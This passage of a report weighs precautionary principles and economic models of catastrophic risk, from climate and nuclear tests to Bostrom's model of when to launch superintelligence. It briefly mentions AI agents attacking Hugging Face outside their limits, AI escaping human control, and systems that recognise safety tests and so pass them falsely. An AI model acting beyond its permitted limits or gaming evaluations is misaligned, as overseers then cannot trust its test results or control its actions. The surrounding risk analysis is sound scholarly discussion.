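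Taleb and colleagues' best point is that doubt about climate models is a reason for more caution, though people who distrust the models often take it as a reason to do less. If the standard deviation of Option Y turns out to be 4 instead of 2, while its mean stays at 6, the chance of disaster on a bell curve rises from 0.13% to 6.7%. The chance of a very good result rises too, but that cannot restore someone who has already been ruined.

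Critics say the precautionary principle would stop people from crossing the road. Taleb and colleagues reply that one pedestrian's death does not cause everyone else to die, and that people learn from small local failures. They also sort technologies by whether the harm stays local. A few nuclear plants can cause terrible but local damage, so cost-benefit analysis applies to them, though the damage from a very large number might not stay local. Genetically modified crops can spread and interbreed with wild plants, so Taleb and colleagues would severely limit them.

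### Choosing by the worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a rule for a narrower set of cases in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). The rule is maximin, which means comparing options by their worst outcomes and choosing the one whose worst outcome is least bad. Followed all the time, it would keep people indoors. Gardiner, who drew on John Rawls's theory of justice, recommended it only under these conditions:

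- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, or good reason to discount the ones they have.
- They care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes they cannot accept.
- The threats are realistic, and not merely imaginable.

Technology B, which could destroy the whole town, meets all four conditions if the engineers' estimate of its risk is close to a guess and the town is already comfortable without the cheap electricity. Under maximin, the town should then not build it. If the town's hospital has no power, the residents care a great deal about the gain, and the rule does not apply. It also does not apply if going without electricity could destroy the town too.

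The condition about gains matters because it lets benefits count before the rule applies. Gardiner's view is therefore more moderate than Taleb and colleagues' view, which applies their principle to systemic ruin whether or not the probabilities are known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for attending to the worst case. Some people are pessimistic because they cannot assign sharp probabilities, while others give bad outcomes extra weight even when they can. Gardiner's rule rests mainly on the first reason.

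Hopster notes that scholars who disagree about most of the precautionary principle seem to agree that it should apply only to realistic threats. But calling a threat realistic is a judgement about its likelihood, and Gardiner's rule is meant for people who cannot judge likelihood well. They must be able to dismiss fanciful threats without knowing enough to calculate probabilities. This is common, although people in this position can still disagree about which threats are fanciful.

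*There is no core to precaution* argues that no single decision rule captures all of precaution. It compares precaution to navigation, where sailors and pilots use several practices to stay out of trouble. A navigator can still have one absolute rule against hitting the rocks, so the argument weakens Gardiner's claim to have found the core of precaution more than it weakens the survival framing.

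### The dismal theorem

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar conclusion using cost-benefit analysis. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he asked how much consumption society should give up now to guarantee one extra unit in the distant future. His "dismal theorem" is that this amount has no upper limit if losses have no known limit and people must learn about the risks from limited data.

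The theorem depends on fat tails. The probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly in a fat-tailed distribution than in a thin-tailed one such as the bell curve, where it falls extremely fast. Weitzman showed that uncertainty produces fat tails even if the true distribution is a bell curve. Nobody knows the curve's exact spread, so an analyst has to average over many possible spreads, and the average has fatter tails than a curve with a known spread. More data make the tails thinner, but no finite amount removes the problem.

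With a fat tail, the probability of larger losses can fall more slowly than the value of extra consumption rises as people get poorer. On a common assumption about risk aversion, an extra unit of consumption is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved. Suppose, in an invented example, that the probability of n successive halvings falls with the tenth power of n. Eleven halvings are then 2.6 times less likely than ten, but an extra unit is worth four times as much after them, so they add more to its expected value. Twelve add more again, and the expected value grows without limit. With a thin tail, the probabilities would eventually fall more than fourfold at each step, and the expected value would be finite.

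Weitzman did not take the infinity literally, and he made the model finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which people die, and linking it to how much society values its own survival. But the answer depends on that value, which nobody knows. In one of his examples, society values survival at 1,000 times yearly consumption per head and faces a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. It should be willing to give up about 83% of its consumption to remove the danger. The other figures in the table use the same formula.

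| Value of survival, in years of consumption per head | Share of consumption worth giving up to remove a 0.5% chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 100 (about the usual value of one statistical life) | 33% |
| 1,000 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

This shows that a cost-benefit analysis can be technically correct and still depend almost entirely on a number its author had to make up. It doesn't prove that societies should spend 83% of their income on preventing extinction. Weitzman thought analysts who leave out the tail should have to justify doing so. The economist William Nordhaus (2010) was less impressed and described the theorem as holding only under limited conditions on uncertainty and risk aversion. Weitzman (2011) later said he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particulars of his model.

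Evidence can also make extreme outcomes look less likely. In 2009, Weitzman drew on 22 studies of climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. On average, they gave about a 5% chance that it exceeds 7°C. At the time, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put the likely range at 2 to 4.5°C, and in 2021 it narrowed this to 2.5 to 4°C. Weitzman's extreme cases now look less likely, though he had called his own figures wildly uncertain.

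Weitzman and Taleb both take catastrophe seriously, but they disagree about genetically modified crops, and neither theory can settle the question without biology. Weitzman argued that evolution has already tested countless mutations, so crops modified to suit farmers are unlikely to outcompete wild plants. Taleb and colleagues answer that natural selection tests each change slowly and locally, while engineers bypass that process and farmers plant the result across whole continents. Farmers have grown these crops for about thirty years without a global disaster. That is good evidence against a 10% yearly risk, which would have allowed so long a run only about 4% of the time, but almost no evidence against a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000.

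### Does the argument prove too much?

If avoiding ruin has absolute priority, almost everything is forbidden, because introducing a new vaccine, launching a satellite or even a conversation between two physicists might somehow contribute to the end of the world. Taleb and colleagues answer that nature has survived trillions of small variations, so the risk from scratching one's nose is practically zero. That reasoning is sensible for such everyday acts, but it is little help with technologies that have no such record.

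Even if preventing irreversible losses does not get absolute priority, a tiny probability of catastrophe can outweigh every other consideration. Suppose someone claims that an experiment has a 1 in a trillion chance of killing everyone. Among the 8 billion people alive, the expected harm is 0.008 deaths, which is negligible. If an analyst also counts 10,000 trillion people who might live in the future, the expected harm rises to about 10,000 deaths, and preventing the experiment outranks many public health programmes. People could then control how the budget is spent by making up frightening risks.

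*In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, a 2026 Homeland Security News Wire article, argues that "existential framing distorts the arithmetic" in current warnings about artificial intelligence, because almost any cost seems tolerable when weighed against extinction. It says the case should rest on probability. The article is right that severity tells us little about probability, but severity does affect how low the probability must be before people go ahead. Skiers routinely accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of a broken leg, but no one would accept the same chance of human extinction for a day's skiing.

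The usual solution is to set a limit on the probability of ruin. No benefit justifies an action that exceeds the limit, and people weigh the costs and benefits of other actions as they normally would.

### Igniting the atmosphere

The best-known attempt to apply such a threshold was made during the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. In 1942 its physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might start a self-sustaining reaction in the air and burn up the atmosphere. As Homeland Security News Wire recounts, Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the reaction could not release energy faster than the atmosphere lost it. The first test went ahead in 1945.

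The threshold is less certain. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, who had run the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago. She reported that he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Bethe later objected that there had never been any such probability, because the physics showed that igniting the atmosphere was impossible. Compton may have meant the number as an illustration, or Buck may have misunderstood him.

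Compton's limit is still useful as an example. About 2.3 billion people were alive at the time, so a three in a million chance of killing everyone meant about 7,000 expected deaths. The war was killing some 27,000 people a day. Someone who only wanted to minimise expected deaths would have accepted a risk of roughly 1 in 3,000 to end the war a month earlier. Compton's limit was about 100 times stricter, so he was either giving extinction special weight or counting the people who would never be born.

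A calculation may also be too unreliable to show that a risk is within its limit, because the chance of a mistake in the analysis can be far larger than the estimated risk, as with Hansson's unsinkable ship. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not react. Bethe's conclusion was stronger than a low estimate of the risk because the calculation left a margin and could be independently checked for mistakes.

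The episode also does not quite support the article that cites it. The Manhattan Project scientists took the idea that the atmosphere might ignite seriously without first demanding extraordinary evidence for it. They saw a physically possible way for it to happen, and they investigated until they were confident that it would not. By that standard, once someone has shown a plausible way for a disaster to occur, the burden of proof falls on those who want to go ahead.

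Anyone who uses the threshold reply to accept a three in a million chance of extinction accepts that some risk of ruin is worth taking for a benefit. They must also drop the claim that ruin is infinitely bad, because a three in a million chance of an infinite harm is still infinitely bad. Weitzman would add that treating small, uncertain probabilities as zero is arbitrary. A defender can answer that risks below the threshold are not treated as zero, and that they still count as very large harms but no longer automatically rule out an action.

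A threshold for each project is not enough either. If 1,000 projects each carry a three-in-a-million chance of ruin, their combined risk is about 0.3%. To have a 99% chance of surviving the next 1,000 years, humanity would have to keep the total risk from everything it does, along with natural disasters, below about 1 in 100,000 a year. Someone would have to divide that total among countries and technologies, and nobody has the authority to do it.

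### When waiting is also dangerous

Caution can itself lead to ruin if a technology would remove some other danger. Suppose humanity faces a 0.1% chance of extinction each year from natural causes and pandemics, and a new technology would end that danger but has a one-off 1% chance of destroying everyone. Humanity's chance of surviving the century is about 90% if nobody ever builds the technology and 99% if people build it now, so someone who cares only about survival should build it.

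She might do better to wait and make the technology safer first. If ten years of research would halve the 1% risk, waiting gives a 98.5% chance of survival, slightly worse than the 99% from building now, because ten more years of the old danger adds more risk than the research removes. If the technology's risk is 5% and research would halve that, waiting improves the chance from 95% to 96.5%. Waiting makes sense as long as each year of research removes more risk from the technology than the old danger adds.

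Taleb and colleagues dismiss arguments of this kind. They compare the claim that the world needs modified crops to prevent famine with urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They blame world hunger on poor economic and agricultural policies, not on a lack of modified crops. They also warn that new interventions tend to bring new dangers, so removing a threat is generally safer than adding a remedy. These points are fair for famine but much weaker for an approaching asteroid, which people could not stop without advanced technology.

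### The same argument about artificial intelligence

A popular argument about AI is that its benefits cannot make up for its worst harms. *The Asymmetric Logic of AI Risk and Reward*, an AI-assisted summary that names no speaker or original interview, argues that speeding up drug discovery doesn't make a system that escapes human control any less dangerous, while a catastrophe could prevent anyone from enjoying the new drugs. This is the absorbing barrier again, and the argument is correct about ruin. But it doesn't show how likely ruin is, and it overlooks benefits that could make other kinds of ruin less likely, such as better defences against pandemics. Benefits can also sometimes compensate for harms that people can recover from.

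Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, is more concerned with when the evidence will arrive. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, though he does not claim that this is precise. He expects the most basic disputes about AI safety to remain open until it is too late to change course, so people will have to act without settling them.

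The 50% deserves little weight. According to Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, a Ukrainian news report that relays remarks published by the Express, Irving used to give a range of 10% to 90% and later decided that the honest thing was to take the middle. He expects his estimate to stay within that range until humanity either survives or doesn't. The midpoint of such a wide range reflects ignorance more than knowledge, and someone who started with a range of 0.1% to 10% could just as honestly take the middle.

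Irving's argument about timing does not need the number. The permissive default from the previous section depends on proof of danger arriving in time to be useful. If the decisive evidence of a catastrophe is the catastrophe itself, waiting for that evidence means accepting the risk. But some evidence comes earlier. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, outsiders learned something about how AI systems behave outside their limits, and nobody died. Irving has to show that incidents like this will not be enough to settle the important questions, which is plausible but hard to establish in advance.

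Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that forecasts of AI catastrophe mean much. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports that nine expert forecasters gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200, while 89 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) and other experts gave a 0.38% chance that it would cause extinction by the end of this century. The questions and dates differ, so the gap is somewhat smaller than it looks. Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably closer, but concludes that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless".

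Even 0.38% is more than 1,000 times the limit attributed to Compton, so someone who accepts that limit doesn't need to know which group of forecasters is right. Véliz could reply that none of these numbers measures anything, and that comparing a guess with a threshold only makes the guess look scientific. But if nobody can estimate the probability, Gardiner's condition about unreliable probabilities is met, and the dispute becomes whether extinction by AI is a realistic possibility or only an imaginable one. The Manhattan Project physicists could answer the equivalent question about the atmosphere because they had equations for how fast a burning gas loses energy. AI researchers have nothing comparable for predicting how a system more capable than its designers would behave.

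## Can survival be weighed against benefits?

Arthur Compton reportedly set a risk limit of three in a million for the atomic bomb, regardless of its benefits. Many economists would instead weigh the two, using models that treat extinction as a very large loss, multiply it by its probability, and compare the result with a technology's benefits. The highest acceptable risk in these models ranges from a few per cent to 97%. Most of this variation comes from different assumptions about how much people would gain by becoming far richer or living far longer, and about whose lives count.

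### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines a planner who controls an AI that makes everyone richer but carries a constant chance of extinction each year. The planner decides how many years to run it before switching it off and keeping the gains.

Suppose a planner is deciding whether to run AI for another year, which would raise consumption by a proportion g and add a probability δ of extinction. If V is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption at the current standard of living, the planner should run the AI as long as g is greater than δ × V. For example, suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year, the chance of extinction is 1% a year, and V is 6, a plausible figure for a rich country given the usual value of a statistical life. Since 10% is more than 1% × 6 = 6%, the planner runs the AI.

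V rises as people get richer, because they value another purchase less and their lives more. The planner stops when V reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls. When consumption doubles, an extra pound is worth half as much as before if γ is 1, and a quarter as much if γ is 2.

| γ | Years of AI | Consumption at the end, as a multiple of today's | Total chance of extinction |
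|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2.4% |

For the same technology with the same dangers, the acceptable chance of extinction is therefore 1 in 3 or 1 in 40, depending on γ, which describes how much people enjoy extra money. If γ is above 1, there is also a limit to how much good money can do. With γ at 2, a planner who rates life today at 6 would rate life with unlimited wealth at only 7, so she would accept at most a 1 in 7 chance of extinction to get it.

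Jones's results change a great deal if AI also lengthens life. If someone has a 1% chance of dying each year and discounts the future by another 1% a year, her remaining life is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years. If AI halves her death rate, it is worth 1/0.015, or about 67 years. She would accept a one-off chance of death of up to 25% for that gain, whatever γ is, because in this model extra years of life, unlike extra money, don't lose value as she gets more of them.

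In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones compares AI with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. The values that governments already place on a life also support heavy spending. At the US Department of Transportation's $13.7 million per life, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $137,000 to each American, more than the country produces per person in a year. Spread over ten years, that would justify spending about a sixth of national income a year, counting only people alive today. If the money removed only a tenth of the risk, the justified amount would fall to about 1.6% a year. Nobody knows how much risk the money would remove, so that number is probably less reliable than the value of a life.

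### When faster progress is safer

Jones assumes that growth and safety conflict. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that they often don't, because faster progress can lower the total risk.

State risk depends on how advanced the world's technology is. Suppose humanity has to pass through a dangerous stage, with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year, to reach a safe one. If the stage lasts 100 years, the total risk is about 9.5%. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the total risk is 4.9%. Stopping halfway would be the worst choice, because the 0.1% annual risk would continue until a catastrophe happened.

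Going back to an earlier level of technology does not help either. The yearly risk may have been much lower in 1924 than it is now, but a world that returned to 1924 would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year, so nearly all the danger in their model comes from people.

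Transition risk is different because it comes from developing something new. If each invention carries a separate risk, as in Jones's model, the total risk depends on how many inventions people develop, not on how fast they develop them. Only stopping then reduces the risk, and stopping altogether is always the safest option.

Faster progress may also make each step more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent this with a number, ζ. In their model, doubling the speed of progress halves the time spent at each stage and multiplies the yearly risk by 2 to the power ζ.

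| ζ | Yearly risk at double speed | Time taken | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the state matters) | the same | half | half |
| 1 (each step has a fixed risk) | doubles | half | the same |
| 2 (haste adds danger) | four times as high | half | doubles |

People who want to slow AI down in effect claim that ζ is above 1, perhaps because faster development leaves less time to test each model before building the next. Speeding AI up for safety's sake makes sense only if ζ is below 1, and neither side has measured it.

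Trammell and Aschenbrenner then add a government that can give up some consumption to reduce the risk. A poor society spends little on safety because it needs the money for other things, while a rich one can afford to be careful. The yearly risk therefore rises with technology and then falls, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve economists use for pollution. With faster growth, society becomes careful sooner.

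In their simulation, the yearly risk is 0.1% today, a figure taken from the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change. It rises for about 25 years and then declines. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise humanity's chance of long-term survival by about 0.7 percentage points, from a starting point of only about 65%. So a planner who makes every trade-off correctly, by the model's standards, still accepts a 35% chance of extinction. If γ is 1 or less, the planner never becomes careful enough, and catastrophe is certain in the end. These results clearly illustrate the objection raised by people who hold the survival framing.

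The case for speed depends on several assumptions, most of which Trammell and Aschenbrenner state themselves. One is that the world will eventually become safer, and quickly enough. If it doesn't, catastrophe will come however fast technology advances, so acceleration at least does not make it more likely.

They also assume that everything speeds up together. In one of their counterexamples, protective measures improve on a fixed schedule and only the dangerous technology accelerates. Suppose the yearly risk is tᵏ/t², where tᵏ is the danger after t years and t² is the protection. If k is below 1, the total risk over all future years is finite and humanity may survive. If acceleration pushes k above 1, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. This second case resembles a world in which companies build more capable AI much faster than researchers learn to control it.

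The last assumption is that governments will eventually respond sensibly. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, faster growth helps largely because it brings strict regulation sooner. With good policy, faster growth can reduce total risk even when ζ is well above 1, but only if one safety measure covers many risky projects at once. Testing a city's wastewater for new diseases does this, unlike protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy separately.

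### Who supplies the safety?

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, gives a reason to doubt that the world will become safer by itself. He thinks that if research continues under present institutions, people are likely to discover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple procedure that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to cause a catastrophe. An easily made pandemic virus would be an example. He also thinks advanced AI would make this discovery happen sooner.

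He admits that his argument here is mostly intuition. He suspects that physicists and chemists share it because they know how much about the physical world people in the past didn't know. Someone who knew nothing of nuclear physics would think it absurd that two lumps of metal, each light enough to carry, could destroy a city when brought together. He suggests that many economists have little feeling for this, which may explain why they worry less about extinction. An economist could answer that physicists have just as little feeling for how societies adapt.

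A recipe for ruin is a state risk that lasts as long as anyone remembers the recipe, unless a defence exists, so racing past it would not help. The order of discoveries can matter more than their overall speed. For example, intercontinental missiles would have been less dangerous if a working missile shield had come first. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that supporting vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens could reduce risk more than changing the speed of all research.

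Nielsen also warns against treating obedient AI as safe AI. A system that did whatever its user wanted could be as dangerous as one that escaped control, if the user belonged to a doomsday cult.

Nielsen sees the central problem as how to supply enough safety, and markets have a poor record of supplying the kind that protects everyone. An airline that crashes loses customers, so it has a reason to invest in safety. But nobody can escape extinction by choosing a different company. Suppose a firm could earn £1 trillion from a product with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. At £2 million a life, the expected loss to 8 billion people is £16 trillion, or 16 times what the product earns. The firm's 10,000 owners and employees bear only £20 million of that loss, so they still gain by selling it. Safety that benefits everyone is undersupplied because the people who pay for it receive almost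 none of the benefit.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner would count all £16 trillion. Without a government that does the same, their model gives much less support to speed.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Both models mainly concern how rich people could become, while *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers how long they could live. Nick Bostrom is a philosopher who helped make extinction from AI a subject of academic study. He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that is far more capable than people, though he gives no exact definition.

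Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, while other writers have compared it to Russian roulette. A healthy person playing roulette could put the gun down, but a patient with severe heart disease will die soon if she refuses the operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously. Bostrom thinks superintelligence could bring about that improvement.

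His simplest model compares launching at once with never launching. Let L0 be the average number of years people can expect to live without superintelligence, L1 the number they can expect if a launch succeeds, and x the chance that it kills everyone immediately. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × L1 is greater than L0, that is, if x is less than 1 − L0/L1.

Bostrom sets L0 at 40 years, roughly the current world average. For L1, he supposes medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. The limit is then 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence extended life to only 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

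These figures give the thousandth year of life the same value as the next one. The formula therefore rates a coin toss between doubling one's remaining years and dying at once as exactly fair, though Bostrom acknowledges that few people would take it. Someone who values a life by the square root of its length would refuse unless the prize was more than four times her remaining years. The highest risk of death she would accept for superintelligence is 1 − √(40/1,400), or 83%. Bostrom's later models use a milder curve, with a parameter of 0.26 instead of the square root's 0.5, in line with studies of how people value longer lives.

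| How people value years of life | Limit if success means 1,400 years | Limit if success means 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts the same | 97% | 33% |
| Mild curve (0.26) | 93% | 26% |
| Square root (0.5) | 83% | 18% |

The limits in the middle column are so high because 1,400 is 35 times 40. Smaller corrections hardly change them. If superintelligence took ten years to produce its cures, L1 would fall to about 1,100, but the first limit would drop only from 97% to 96%. The model takes for granted that superintelligence would multiply human life by 35, which may not be true.

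Bostrom has since said that he did not mean the 97% figure as an acceptable risk, only as the point below which launching raises life expectancy under these assumptions. The confusion is partly his fault, since he titled the relevant table "Acceptable AI-risk". The working paper also calls it "clear" that a fairly early launch would raise life expectancy, while the online version, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calls it "plausible".

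### How long to wait for a better surgeon

Bostrom's fuller models allow for delaying superintelligence, much as a patient can postpone an operation until surgeons become more skilled. Each year of waiting lets researchers make superintelligence safer, but some people die in the meantime.

In the simplest version of the model, it is best to launch once the risk of killing everyone has fallen to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r). Here m0 is a person's yearly chance of dying now, 1 in 40, and m1 is that chance after a successful launch, 1 in 1,400. The speed of safety research is r, which is about 0.105 if research cuts the risk by 10% a year. At that speed, it is best to launch when the risk reaches about 19%. If research halved the risk every year, the threshold would be about 3%. If research cut the risk by only 1% a year, the threshold would be 69%, because more people would die during a longer wait than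 the added safety would save.

The formula treats 2.5% of people dying this year as being as bad as a 2.5% chance that everyone dies this year. These are world-scale versions of technologies A and B from the start of the report. People who thought B was worse than A will reject the formula, and others should have no objection to it.

Bostrom also discounts the future by 3% a year, assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good, and uses the mild curve from the table above. The next table gives the best waiting time and, in brackets, the remaining chance of catastrophe at launch.

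| Yearly cut in the risk | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 days (20%) | 4.4 years (48%) | 46 years (60%) |
| 10% | 1.1 years (18%) | 8.4 years (21%) | 14 years (22%) |
| 50% | 2.3 years (4%) | 3.6 years (4%) | 4.5 years (4%) |

Bostrom emphasises that most of the waits are short, but the figures in brackets deserve at least as much attention. Even the most favourable row ends with a 1 in 25 chance of killing everyone, more than 10,000 times Compton's limit.

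But safety research may not advance at a steady pace. Bostrom expects it to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it, because researchers could then study the system itself. In his main scenarios, research cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, then at 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. He advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to that point and then pausing briefly.

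Suppose the system would normally take five years to build, and the risk would start at 20%. If developers could skip the five years, the optimal choice in the model would be to do so and then pause for about 1.3 years, by which time the risk would be about 10%. For most starting risks, the optimal pause lasts from a few months to a few years.

Bostrom chose these rates to illustrate the idea, and no data support them. If safety research turned out to be slow even with the finished system, there would be little reason to hurry towards it. The advice also depends on someone being able to pause at the right moment. Bostrom thinks a leading company could use up its lead to pause, but he puts current leads at a few months, less than the 1.3 years in the example. If the pause never happened, people would have hurried into the full 20% risk. He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such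 as driving the work into secret or military programmes, or becoming a permanent ban.

In another version, nobody knows the starting risk, and developers run safety tests during the pause. They launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it fails. Across Bostrom's eight scenarios, the average risk at launch is still between 4% and 21%. The model assumes that a system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe fails a test 30% of the time. If the system could recognise tests, which is the problem OpenAI faces with its safety cases, it would pass too often and the developers would launch too early.

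Longer lives might also come without superintelligence. If ordinary medicine, perhaps with the help of more limited AI, raised life expectancy to 400 years, people would lose much less by waiting. With research cutting the risk by 10% a year, the simplest formula would then recommend launching once the risk had fallen to about 1.7%, instead of 19%. Starting from a 50% risk, the wait would grow from about 9 years to 32. Bostrom accepts this, and says that a 90% fall in the rate of ageing within five years might justify waiting 50 years. He doubts that near-term AI would save many lives quickly, because new treatments need clinical trials and time to spread. Still, people who fear superintelligence have a constructive alternative, which is to put money and AI tools into medical research and leave superintelligence for later.

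### The people left out of the sum

Bostrom takes what he calls a person-affecting view, which counts only people who are already alive. He left the alternative, which also counts everyone who might live later, for future work. The choice matters because everyone alive today will die, whereas humanity can continue. If natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending the species in a year, surgery is a poor comparison for the species unless man-made dangers other than AI are severe. Bostrom argued in 2003 that if all future lives count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely.

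A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked everything on a slim chance of immortality, in which case humanity would probably have died out long ago. Replying to another reader who also criticised the person-affecting view, Bostrom said he would not argue that the view is correct. He said it may be one part of a more complicated morality, or one group in a "moral parliament" where different views bargain with each other, and he thinks its implications are worth knowing.

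That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but a thought experiment shows that the result supports little on its own. Imagine a procedure that is certain to kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and gives the other 3% a life expectancy slightly above 1,400 years. Under the simple model, it scores no lower than a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer the procedure, because some people are certain to survive and can have children, yet almost everyone would call it an atrocity.

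Bostrom answers that deliberately killing people may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to develop is not, even if the numbers are the same. He adds that the procedure would leave survivors and victims with very unequal lives. Both points are reasonable, but they rely on moral considerations that his models leave out. If such considerations can rule out the procedure, critics can reasonably ask whether other omitted considerations can rule out the launch.

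Another argument against delay applies even if future lives matter. Utilitarians who favour delay usually say that extinction would destroy nearly all the value of the future, so even a small reduction in the probability of extinction is worth a long wait. An asteroid that killed everyone would have that effect, but if AI systems killed humanity and then built a civilisation of their own, the future would not be empty. Anyone who gives equal weight to all beings with experiences needs a reason to think that this civilisation would be worth less than a human one. Without such a reason, the argument goes, the case for delay rests on a preference for preserving the human species, which is not a utilitarian concern. The interests of people now alive would then decide the matter, and unless they think the risk is high, they should want better medicine soon.

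The argument exposes an assumption that many supporters of delay leave unstated. But nobody knows whether AI systems would have experiences at all, or what they would value. Proponents reply that, given this ignorance, an AI civilisation could be worth far more than ours or far less. Even so, the options are not equal, because only delay is reversible. Humanity could later create AI successors if it concluded that their lives would be good, but if machines that felt nothing had already replaced humanity, nobody would be left to regret the change. People can also object to being killed without any special attachment to the species, and proponents concede that the deaths would be terrible.

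### Who agrees to the operation?

People differ in how much they have to lose by waiting. Under the simplest formula, if research cuts the risk by 10% a year, someone with five years left should want a launch as soon as the risk is below 65%, while someone with 70 years left should wait until it is about 11%. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. He adds that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would bring the launch date forward further.

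Bostrom considers one view that favors waiting. Some people think that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but that living much longer adds little, in which case the young would have the most to lose from a failed launch. He suspects that people who hold this view are really thinking of the illness and loneliness of old age, which he assumes superintelligence would cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health.

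In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, raises a different objection, that Bostrom does not mention consent. A surgeon asks for the patient's consent before operating, but a launch would be like operating on 8 billion people at once, most of whom nobody had asked. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

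He also thinks the models misrepresent what people want. He believes most people would refuse a 95% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000, and would also refuse a 20% or even a 1% chance. He offers no survey to support this. But the studies behind Bostrom's curve measure how people value the length of their own lives, and someone might accept a risk for herself that she would never impose on her children. Bostrom says such concerns roughly cancel out, because people who want to protect their children by waiting also have ageing parents who would benefit from speed. Häggström replies that he also cares about people not yet born, whom the calculation leaves out.

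Häggström worries most about how others will use the paper. Bostrom says he is leaving future people to later work, which looks to Häggström like a way to avoid responsibility for a conclusion that impatient AI executives will welcome. A reader raised a similar concern about another disclaimer, that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The reader expected people to quote the paper in favour of speed anyway, and Bostrom admitted that this was plausible. On who should decide, Bostrom answered that one can analyse a patient's options without taking the decision away from her, and that the real decision about AI will probably not be made through the most legitimate process.

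The second half of that answer is realistic, but it also strengthens Häggström's case. If a few companies or governments are likely to decide, a launch that might be good for the average person is still not something they have strong reason to go ahead with unasked. A majority vote would have a different problem, because people who have time to wait could outvote those who don't. There will be only one launch, so it cannot satisfy both someone who would launch at 65% and someone who would wait for 11%.

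## On what grounds have technologies been halted before?

Technologies have usually been halted by small groups, often the scientists who did the work or the government that paid for it, and never by a vote of the world's population. Biology has the best-documented examples, including one halt on creating an organism that nobody has yet made.

### Recombinant DNA

In June 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg about Berg's plan to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Pollack worried that the hybrid might get into *E. coli*, which laboratories use for such work and which also lives in the human gut. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the risky part of the experiment, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Donald Fredrickson directed the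 National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, during most of the dispute that followed.

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. By 1973 an enzyme that cuts DNA and leaves "sticky" ends had made the joining easy, and laboratories were sharing the enzyme freely. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists everywhere, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and the other would link the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

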